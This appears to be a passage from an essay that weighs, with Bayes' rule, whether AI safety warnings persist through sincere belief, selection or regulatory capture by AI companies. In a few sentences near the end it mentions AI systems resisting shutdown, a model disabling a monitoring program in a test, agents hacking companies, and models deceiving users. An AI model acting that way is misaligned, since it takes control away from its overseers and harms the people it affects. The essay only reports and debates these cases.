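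Anthropic also had something to gain. Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and that he encourages them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and worries that candidates may name such practices to fit in. Either way, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire. If it also reassures officials and investors, a company that cared nothing about catastrophe might have made the same announcement. Suppose a sincere Anthropic had a 60% chance of making it and a cynical one had a 40% chance. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should then raise their probability that Anthropic is sincere from 50% to 60%.

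That is still some evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic had suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). He thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". A company with that aim would have preferred to start training in November.

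Anthropic's other new commitment could put it at a greater disadvantage. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping to this rule throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. But Anthropic has adopted the rule only as an experiment, and can drop it just when it becomes a serious disadvantage. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days so inadequate that it "very nearly makes me speechless". He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver should stop. Amodei thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, so we should expect a small slowdown from him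 whether he is sincere or wants credit for slowing down without giving up much. A delay that lasted until a rival overtook Anthropic would do much more to distinguish these explanations.

### Honest beliefs that suit the believer

Motivated reasoning, in which people's interests affect what they honestly believe, falls between lying and following the evidence. A landlord may spend an evening looking for mistakes in a study that favours rent control, but accept a study against it after reading only the summary. He isn't lying, and he may never notice that he checked one study more carefully than the other.

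The head of an AI company would normally want to conclude that AI is safe. Tobacco executives, for example, did not convince themselves that cigarettes were deadlier than doctors said. Ordinary motivated reasoning should therefore make people in the industry less alarmed than outsiders. The most famous example fits this prediction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 and now warns that AI could destroy humanity, and Bengio also campaigns about the danger. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and, as Alexander notes, says he isn't worried. Three people prove little, but this case is the opposite of what critics would expect if they think the alarm comes from people with companies to promote.

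Motivated reasoning explains Amodei's views on how to respond to the danger better than it explains his belief in the danger. He believes that AI could be catastrophic, that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that a company like Anthropic should therefore be among those building it. The belief in catastrophe is inconvenient for him, but the other two justify his company's existence. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to" claim that good practice can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. People who share Amodei's fears but have no AI company often reach a different conclusion. Häggström wants to stop. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

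Motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would selection, since someone who thought in 2021 that nobody could build AI safely would not have co-founded Anthropic. The pattern could also reflect an honest disagreement about China, whose progress Amodei fears more than his critics do. The critics have interests too. A safety researcher's job and standing depend on AI being dangerous, which probably sometimes affects how carefully they read a reassuring paper.

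If motivated reasoning is at work, neither deliberate capture nor the sincere-belief account is quite right, because nobody is deceiving anyone but the evidence alone doesn't explain what people believe. The benefit would also help sustain the discourse, since success makes a belief comfortable, the belief produces more advocacy, and the advocacy may bring more success. In Anthropic's case, this could help explain why people keep arguing that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it. It would not explain warnings from people who want Anthropic to stop building AI.

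We could separate motivated reasoning from selection by following the same people over time. Researchers could ask applicants to AI companies whether they favour a pause, then ask them all again two years later, including those who went elsewhere. If those who joined had always been less keen on a pause, the companies selected them. If they started with the same opinions as the others but came to favour a pause less as their shares gained value, they probably changed their minds because of their interests, although they would also have learned things at work that outsiders don't know. Surveying Anthropic's employees before and after they can sell their shares could also show whether those who sell become more willing to see the company stop.

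## Weighing the rival explanations together

Until somebody runs such surveys, we have to choose among selection, deliberate capture and sincere belief using evidence that usually fits more than one of them. Amodei's 2013 warning fits sincere belief, but it also fits selection, in which investors picked people who already held his views. So we have to ask how much more likely the evidence would be under one explanation than under another.

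The comparison works best if only one of the explanations can be true. Each one here is therefore a claim about the main reason AI safety discourse persists, meaning the cause whose absence would shrink the discourse most. "Selection" covers only unplanned feedback, so it doesn't overlap with deliberate capture.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The table gives rough judgments of how likely each observation would be under each explanation. Several of the observations are hypothetical.

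| Observation | Selection | Deliberate capture | Sincere belief | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety groups that publish findings harmful to an incumbent lose grants and access, though their work is as good as before | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Selection |
| Proposals that suit incumbents outlast equally well-supported ones, even where no company lobbied | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Selection |
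| Internal messages give shutting out rivals as the reason for a safety campaign | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Capture |
| A company privately asks officials for harsher rules on its rivals than it defends in public | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Capture |
| People with nothing to gain gave the same warnings before the companies existed | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Belief |
| Concern rises and falls with evidence about the danger, whatever happens to company profits | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Belief |
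| Chief executives warn about AI in public | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |
| At least one large company gains from a safety law | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |
| Safety organisations grow while AI companies grow | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |
| A company endorses a law that requires what it already does | Likely | Likely | Likely | None |

People on both sides of the dispute rely heavily on the last four observations. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2021), in *Understanding Bayesianism*, point out that evidence that is equally likely under two hypotheses can't help us choose between them. Some company would probably gain from a safety law even if belief alone sustained the discourse, so the fact that one gains does little to distinguish the explanations. A comparison with other industries could be more informative. If AI safety laws favoured market leaders far more often than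 safety laws for other dangerous products did, selection and capture would both become more probable.

### Why oil companies supported a carbon price

Political scientists have had a similar argument about oil companies. Since about 2015, several of the largest have supported moderate climate policies, such as a tax on carbon emissions. They may have been hedging against stricter laws, or they may have wanted an advantage over competitors, since many of them were moving from oil into natural gas and a carbon tax hurts coal more than gas. Vormedal and two colleagues concluded in a 2020 article that the companies were probably not hedging.

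Fairfield and Charman (2025) re-examined the article's evidence in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*. They asked whether each piece of evidence would be less surprising if the main motive were hedging or if it were competitive advantage. In 2017, for example, four oil companies helped create a campaign for an American carbon tax that would have replaced some federal regulations. The first version of the proposal would also have protected them from climate lawsuits. Fairfield and Charman judged this about 16 times as likely under hedging as under competitive advantage. Three other pieces of evidence favoured competitive advantage, by factors of about 2.5, 2 and 5 (converted from their decibel scale).

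Those three factors multiply to 25, so the evidence as a whole favoured competitive advantage by 25 to 16, or about 1.6 to 1. Fairfield and Charman first thought hedging four times as likely as competitive advantage, and ended up thinking it about two and a half times as likely. The evidence hardly changed their minds, although each piece had seemed to fit a story.

This mistake is easy to make when nobody works out what the rival explanation would predict. Fairfield and Charman found 56 relevant articles in two leading environmental politics journals, and only ten made some effort to test a rival explanation against concrete evidence. People arguing about Anthropic's motives often skip this step too, for example when they rely on its endorsement of SB 53, which fits both concern about safety and commercial self-interest.

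### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Fairfield and Charman's method is Bayes' rule in its odds form. For two explanations, H₁ and H₂, and a piece of evidence, E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

The left side is the odds on H₁ against H₂ after we know the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before we know the evidence. P(E | H₁), called a likelihood, is the probability that we would see this evidence if H₁ were true. We get the new odds by multiplying the old odds by the ratio of the likelihoods.

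The likelihoods in the following example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the calculation. All three explanations start out equally probable.

| | Selection | Capture | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Likelihood that warnings predate the companies | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood that most large developers fund opposition to safety laws | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
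| Likelihood that a company that favours regulation drafts a bill critics call self-serving | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Product of the three likelihoods | 0.072 | 0.048 | 0.216 |
| Final probability | 21% | 14% | 64% |

The odds of belief against selection start at 1 to 1. The early warnings multiply them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, the opposition to safety laws by 3, and the draft bill by two-thirds, which gives 3 to 1. To get the percentages, we divide each explanation's product by the sum of all three products, which is 0.336.

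We would expect early warnings if people find the arguments convincing, so belief gets 0.9. Selection gets 0.6 because investors can favour people with long-held convictions, though they could equally favour recent converts. Capture gets only 0.2 because a plan to profit from fear doesn't require the fear to be older than the company, although a company can exploit a fear that other people spread first, as Philip Morris did.

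The second observation covers companies' own political spending, lobbying, trade groups and donations by executives. Sincere belief makes this opposition fairly likely because that account concerns why the discourse persists, and campaigners and academics can sustain it while most companies fight the laws they propose. Capture gets 0.3 because one company could have a plan that the others oppose.

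The third observation is Anthropic's leaked draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds two complaints about it. Outside evaluators could certify themselves, and a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not have to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model on sale. A company looking after itself might well write this, so capture gets 0.8.

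The belief explanation still gets 0.4, because a company can fear both AI and the government. Hashim attributes the draft to a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino says the draft put into legal language ideas that Anthropic had been advocating for months. This makes a hidden plan less likely.

Someone who starts out suspicious will reach a different answer. If they give capture a starting probability of 60% and the other two explanations 20% each, the same evidence will bring them to 33% for capture, 17% for selection and 50% for belief.

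The percentages also depend on one of these three explanations being right. Suppose we add a fourth, that the discourse persists mainly because audiences enjoy frightening stories, and give it likelihoods of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. If all four start out equally probable, the probability of the belief explanation falls to 40% and the new explanation gets 37%. Belief is still three times as probable as selection, but it is no longer clearly the most probable explanation.

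### When incumbents fight safety laws

The most debatable number in the example is selection's 0.2. It rests on the assumption that incumbents benefit from safety laws, so most of them wouldn't pay to defeat those laws. A critic could reply that companies misjudge their interests, or that they fight only the strict laws and leave the mild ones that suit them. If we accept this and raise the 0.2 to 0.5, selection rises to about 41%, capture falls to 11% and belief falls to 49%. The odds of belief against selection drop from 3:1 to 1.2:1 without any new evidence about AI companies.

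Either number can be reasonable, depending on the critic's claim. A critic who says that the discourse lasts because it produces laws that incumbents want should accept 0.2. The higher figure, 0.5, can be defended if the claim is that incumbents' opposition blocks costly proposals, but that claim helps explain only the laws, not the warnings.

Choosing 0.5 also makes the opposite finding weaker evidence for selection. Under any one explanation, the probabilities of a finding and its opposite must add up to 1. With the original numbers, the finding that most large developers do not fund opposition has a probability of 0.8 under selection, twice the 0.4 under belief, so it would have been decent evidence for selection. After the change, its probability under selection is 0.5, only slightly higher than under belief.

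If the functional claim is true, the probability that incumbents fight safety laws and the probability that they don't must add up to 1, so a critic can't put the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.8. Anyone who makes the claim therefore has to say in advance how likely it makes incumbents to fight safety laws.

### Counting the same evidence twice

We can multiply likelihoods only if each one takes account of the evidence we have already used. For two pieces of evidence, the rule is

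P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H)

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, give the example of an informant who, in December, tells a researcher a story that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant may have read it there, so the two sources together are weaker evidence than two independent sources would be.

Suppose someone enters three early warnings separately in the calculation: Amodei's 2013 debate, Altman's 2015 blog post and Amodei's 2017 podcast. If each gets likelihoods of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 under the three explanations, belief rises from 64% to 86% and capture falls from 14% to 1%. But given what Amodei thought in 2013, he was likely to say something similar in 2017 whichever explanation is true, so the podcast should get nearly the same likelihood under all three and barely change the result. Altman's post deserves a little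 more weight than the podcast because he is a different person, though people in such a small field influenced one another.

Critics can make the same mistake with the draft bill. Hashim calls it weak, and his article quotes Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry". These three opinions make it more likely that the draft is weak, but they all concern one action by Anthropic and shouldn't be counted as evidence of three.

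The three observations in the example may also be connected. If spending by other developers made a strict federal law harder to pass, a company that sincerely wanted some law might respond with a weaker draft. Taking the spending into account would then raise the likelihood of the draft under sincere belief above 0.4. It might also raise the likelihood under selection or capture, so we can't assume that the correction would favour sincere belief.

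### Mixed causes

The 64% in the example is the probability that belief is the main reason the discourse persists, not the share of the discourse that belief explains. Suppose we knew for certain that seven of ten safety proposals persisted because people found them convincing, two because of selection and one because a company had planned it. We would then be certain that belief was the main reason overall, even though one proposal was a case of deliberate capture.

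Many people will want to say that all three causes matter. Bennett and colleagues consider "both matter" too vague to test, because it doesn't specify how the causes combine. They use rebellion as an example. Greed and grievance might each make a rebellion more likely independently, or greedy leaders might be able to start one only when their followers have grievances. We can write similar hypotheses about belief and company money, and each predicts something different if the companies' money disappeared:

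- Belief produces the warnings, and company money affects which ones the public hears. The number of warnings would barely change, but their content would.
- Belief and company money each produce some of the warnings. The discourse would shrink by about the amount that the companies had added.
- Warnings last only where people believe them and companies pay for them. Most of the discourse would collapse.

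When a single decision may have had mixed motives, we can compare hypotheses about how much each motive contributed. Fairfield and Charman (2017) consider presidents who broke their promises to protect domestic industries, perhaps to serve voters' interests and perhaps for personal gain. They suggest five hypotheses, ranging from almost entirely voters' interests, through an equal mixture, to almost entirely personal gain. We could do the same for Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, with safety at one end and commercial advantage at the other. The difficulty is deciding what separates "mostly for safety" from "almost entirely for safety". One answer is to ask whether Anthropic would still have endorsed the law if it had expected to lose, say, $10 million or $1 billion by it.

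The mix of explanations probably also differs by company, proposal and year. OpenAI's request for licensing in 2023, Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 and Anthropic's draft bill in 2026 need separate explanations. Some evidence is relevant to more than one of them, but Amodei's opinions in 2013 are very weak evidence of why Altman asked for licences in 2023.

Dividing the question by company, proposal and year makes it tempting to pick out only the cases that look like capture. Four companies, five proposals and four years give 80 combinations. If one in twenty looked like capture by chance, a critic who checked them all would find four examples. The critic should therefore choose the combinations before looking at the evidence, and also report the ones that didn't look like capture.

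### Testing the accusation in the same way

The accusation that safety discourse serves the leading companies also serves the interests of some accusers. Besides Andreessen Horowitz, the apparently self-serving accusers whom Wei and colleagues cite include LeCun, who then worked for Meta, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. Meta and Hugging Face both had a stake in open-weight models, which strict safety rules could make harder to release.

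Investors could plausibly benefit if voters think a safety law is a trick by Anthropic. Legislators would be less likely to pass the law, and investors whose companies would have had to comply would save money. The exemptions for small developers limit that saving for startups.

A feedback mechanism is also plausible. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that the super PAC network Leading the Future aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. A politician who wanted its support would have a reason to repeat the accusation. But nobody has shown that politicians who repeated it received more money or stayed in office longer.

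There is also good evidence that many accusers are sincere. Stigler published his theory of regulatory capture in 1971, long before AI companies could have been its target. *Law Proofing the Future* gives a reason to worry that doesn't depend on anyone's investments: officials who know they lack expertise seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have interests of their own. Noah wants AI regulation, so he gains nothing by discrediting it. Lonsdale has interests on both sides, and in one appearance he both praised Anthropic's performance and criticised its approach to regulation, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*.

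If early warnings and disinterested supporters are evidence that safety campaigners are sincere, they are also evidence that people who worry about capture are sincere.

We can learn more about accusers by checking whether they object when companies on their own side do the same thing. Wei's interviewees described companies telling officials that regulation would make America lose an AI race with China, and promoting "builders" who say that anyone who really understands AI isn't afraid of it. These messages could serve the companies just as well as warnings about extinction, and someone whose real concern is corporate influence should criticise both.

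### Four common errors

1. The commonest error is to infer a cause from a benefit. Someone shows that SB 53 suits Anthropic and concludes that this is why people campaigned for it. To spot the error, look for the evidence behind the word "because". If it consists entirely of facts about who gained, the argument has established only the benefit claim.

2. A second error is to change the beneficiary partway through. An argument may begin with Anthropic's interests and end with those of "the industry". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The total includes both Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz, which were paying for opposite sides. It is good evidence of how much money AI has brought into politics, but it can't tell us whether "the industry"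 wanted safety laws. To spot this error, compare the name of the beneficiary at the start of the argument with the name at the end.

3. People also change the time scale, which was Elster's complaint about Marxists. When a law costs a company money this year, they say it will pay off later. In the oil case, Fairfield and Charman found that the weight of a 2017 letter from Exxon depended partly on whether "hedging" meant protection against policies then under debate or against anything a later government might propose. Ask for a date by which the benefit should appear, and ask who was already counting on it.

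4. The last error is to treat all safety advocates as one actor. Critics sometimes use a campaigner's call for a pause as evidence of what Anthropic wants. Yet Calvin and Mowshowitz both attacked Anthropic's draft, and in the same month Bengio advised people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies altogether. To spot the error, replace "the AI safety people" with a name and see whether the sentence is still true. "The AI safety people want rules that protect Anthropic" may sound plausible, but it is plainly false of Coxon, who called for a pause.

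## What the answer implies about whether the warnings are true

AI could be dangerous even if the critics are right that people keep warning about it mainly because the warnings benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune (Messer, 2026), claims that the death of humanity is not coming and that "everyone selling you that story is selling you something". The second claim, even if accurate, doesn't support the first. House fires are a real danger even though people who sell fire extinguishers profit from talk about them. Messer instead predicts "the most magical age in human history", a story that would also help to sell AI.

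### The genetic fallacy

Philosophers call judging a belief merely by its origin the genetic fallacy. *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives the example of someone who opposes smoking bans because the Nazis introduced one. Smoking is harmful no matter who campaigned against it, and researchers would have found this out even if the Nazi party had never existed.

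A bad source usually leaves a belief unsupported, but the belief may still be true. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that even a toy fortune-telling ball answers half of all yes-or-no questions correctly. To conclude from its source that a belief is probably false, we would need a source that is wrong more often than right, such as a teenager who disagrees with their parents about everything. Klement thinks such sources are rare.

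### When the origin of a belief matters

We sometimes have good reason to care where a belief came from. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay by Yudkowsky, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We can't check all the positions it has examined, but we trust its moves because we know how it searches for them. If we learned that it chose moves at random, we would stop trusting it, although its next move might still be a good one.

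Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out this kind of reasoning in two premises. Applied to AI, it would run:

1. **Causal premise:** People believe that AI could cause a catastrophe because the belief benefits the leading companies.
2. **Epistemic premise:** This process would have spread the belief whether or not it was true.
3. **Conclusion:** These people are not justified in believing it.

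The argument's conclusion is about the people who believe the warnings, so it can't show that AI is safe. As Kahane notes, there may also be a debunking argument against the other side. Investors who would lose money from regulation have a motive to believe that AI is harmless, whether or not it is.

The causal premise requires the companies' benefit to explain the belief so completely that evidence played no part. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Kahane's example is that Einstein might never have arrived at the theory of relativity if he had been a more talented musician, which is no objection to the theory. Similarly, someone may study AI safety only because Coefficient Giving offered her a grant, but the grant doesn't explain her conclusions if her experiments could have changed her mind. The companies' benefit may fully explain the belief of an investor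 who repeats the warnings without having read any of the research. It is a much less plausible explanation for everyone who worries about AI, since the warnings are older than the companies and researchers' estimates of the risk barely changed when AI became a huge business.

Even if both premises were true, we would lose only one kind of evidence for the warnings, the fact that many people believe them. Kahane quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought that if we would all have some attitude whether or not it was justified, our all having it is no reason to think it justified, though it still might be. So if the debunking argument succeeded, we could no longer cite the 30,000 signatures on the 2023 pause letter as evidence that the warnings are true, and we would have to look at the arguments themselves.

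### Evidence we can check

Many of those arguments are public. One is that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A reader can look for a flaw in this argument without knowing who paid the person who wrote it. Similarly, if a laboratory reports that its model disabled a monitoring program during a test, other researchers with access to the model can repeat the test.

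There is also evidence from real incidents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, a Reuters report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, and a report by the research group Transluce on rogue agent activity it found on urlquery.net. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation, so its evidence isn't entirely independent of the companies. But none of these findings would be less credible if Amodei turned out to have selfish motives for his essays.

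This evidence doesn't establish that AI will kill everyone. An agent that breaks into another company's computers shows that developers can lose control of a system. Predicting human extinction requires further assumptions about how capable later systems will be and whether people could stop them. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the tacit assumptions behind such arguments. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) concludes that the case for extinction is "a speculative hypothesis amplified by a speculative financial bubble". Calling the hypothesis speculative is a criticism of the evidence that would matter even if no company profited from the warnings, while the claim about a bubble concerns only how the hypothesis became popular.

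Kahane thinks debunking arguments are strongest where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. When a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10%, that number does not come from an experiment. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against that estimate than against the claim that AI agents can break into computers.

### How much to discount a company's warning

Most people can't rerun the experiments, so they have to decide how far to trust the people who warn them. Bayes' rule shows how to discount a warning from an interested party without ignoring it. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can also advertise the technology's power, so a company might warn the public even if the danger were not real. Suppose it would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The warning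 then multiplies the odds of real danger by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

Suppose an outsider with little to gain would warn with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. The outsider's warning then multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 4.5. Someone who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real has odds of 1 to 4. The company's warning alone would raise that chance to about 27%, and the outsider's alone to about 53%.

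The debunking argument removes all the evidential value of a warning only if the multiplier is exactly 1, that is, if the company would be equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the multiplier were below 1, which is possible. A company with disappointing models might talk about extinction to keep its investors interested, while a company that had found a serious danger might hide it. But a critic would have to show that AI companies behave this way, and showing that they profit from warnings doesn't establish that.

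With these numbers, we would learn more from the company's silence than from its warning. The company would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not, so silence would divide the odds of danger by four and reduce its probability from 20% to about 6%. Even someone who dismisses Anthropic's warnings as marketing should lower their estimate of the danger if Anthropic stopped issuing them, unless they suspect that it had found something it wanted to hide.

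### When selection shapes the evidence

The critics can reply, with good reason, that we can check only the experiments somebody funded and hear only from the outsiders somebody chose to quote.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 experts would warn about AI if it were dangerous, and 100 would if it were not. A newspaper that wants to quote ten alarmed experts can easily find them in either case, so the quotes should hardly change its readers' minds, even if the warnings are honest and independent. A survey of a random sample would be much more informative, because about half the experts in it would be alarmed if AI were dangerous and about a tenth if it were not. The same problem affects experiments. Five tests in which a model deceived its users would be alarming if researchers had run ten tests, and much less so if they had run 10,000 and published only those five.

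There is good evidence that researchers neglect some risks. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and gave less attention to bias. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial uses.

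The figure for the universities was just 6%, so companies' reluctance to study their own products can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues point out that outsiders lack data on how people use the models, because the companies hold those records. A professor who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in ordinary use may have no way to find out.

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found ten on threats to users' thinking or mental health, and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities through reliance on AI. They suggest several causes, including companies' commercial incentives and the industry's influence over academic research. They also suggest that these harms are harder to measure than, say, violent content, and admit that their list of causes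 rests heavily on their own perceptions.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks something similar happened in politics. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, in his account, point to a greater future harm. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, but that by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the companies' warning about extinction. However, ChatGPT was released between those dates, and we would expect the same timing if it had made politicians take AI more seriously.

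If nobody studies addiction to chatbots, we will probably underestimate it, and we may wrongly rank it far below extinction. This is a serious problem for anyone dividing a research budget. But a lack of research on addiction doesn't make extinction any less likely. To show that selection has exaggerated the risk of extinction, critics would need evidence that reassuring results about extinction had gone unfunded or unpublished.

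Selection could also hide danger, as it did in the cardiology case when drug companies dropped Winkle. Strauss and colleagues think AI companies also have economic and reputational reasons to play down the risks of their products. So the critics' reply should make us less confident in the published evidence, but we can't infer from it whether the true danger is smaller or larger than that evidence suggests. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on AI systems in use, which would help correct errors in both directions.

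### Origin, function and falsehood

Warnings can be a harmful distraction even when every one of them is true. The philosopher Raymond Geuss, in a text reprinted in Eagleton's anthology *Ideology* (1994), distinguishes three grounds for criticising an ideology: false or unsupported beliefs, a harmful function, and a tainted origin. He says a tainted origin is a good reason to examine the beliefs more carefully than usual, but not by itself a reason to reject them. He also notes that an ideology can divert attention from social conflicts even if none of its beliefs are false.

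Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. This is a criticism of how the warnings function, and she could be right even if AI really does threaten humanity. Proof that the warnings distract people would therefore not show that they are false.

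Michael Rosen, in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology*, adds that a belief can be ideological and still be true. He imagines people who have no scientific astronomy but believe that the earth circles the sun, because they think of the sun as a king and the earth as the king's subjects. Somebody who fears AI only because their employer does might, like them, be right for a bad reason.

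Rosen mainly criticizes the theory that unjust societies survive by producing the false beliefs they need. Like Elster, he objects that its defenders offer no mechanism. He finds it unsurprising that rulers believe what suits them, but thinks it is hard to explain why the people who lose out would believe it too. Similarly, it is easier to see why Amodei might believe that a careful company should build AI than why a professor with no shares in Anthropic would.

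Kogelmann's *The demand and supply of false consciousness* suggests that the ruling class's ideas dominate because believing them benefits the oppressed. Similarly, if worrying about extinction helps a junior researcher's career, that would help explain why she holds the belief, but we would still need to check whether it is true.

Rosen also criticises a shortcut that critics of AI companies might take. They might argue that because the companies are harming the public and people worry about extinction instead, the companies must have deceived them. This assumes that the worry about extinction is mistaken, which is part of what the critic needs to prove. People may also put up with present harms without being deceived. Rosen compares them to hostages who know that together they could overpower a lone gunman but can't coordinate an attack. Families living near a noisy data centre may likewise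 know exactly what is wrong but lack the means to organise against it.

### True warnings and good laws

Whether a warning is true and whether a law is worth having are separate questions. Suppose compulsory audits cost society $200 million a year, including the higher prices customers pay because two small developers have closed. Suppose also that the audits cut the risk of a $1 trillion accident by a tenth.

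If the chance of the accident without audits is 1 in 100 each year, the audits prevent an average of $1 billion in damage a year and are worth having even if they make Anthropic richer. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, they prevent an average of $10 million a year and cost more than they save. If the chance is 1 in 100 but the auditors only check paperwork and prevent nothing, the law wastes $200 million a year even though the danger is real.

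Anthropic's profit doesn't settle any of these cases, just as the bootleggers' profits could not settle whether bars should close on Sundays. The closure of the small developers does matter, because it is a harm caused by the law, and it gives legislators a reason to consider exempting small firms. Whether an exemption would sacrifice much of the protection depends on how dangerous those firms' models are.

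People can therefore accept the warnings but oppose a particular law, as Mowshowitz did when he criticised Anthropic's draft bill. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could also support SB 53, because it requires developers to report critical incidents far less serious than extinction.
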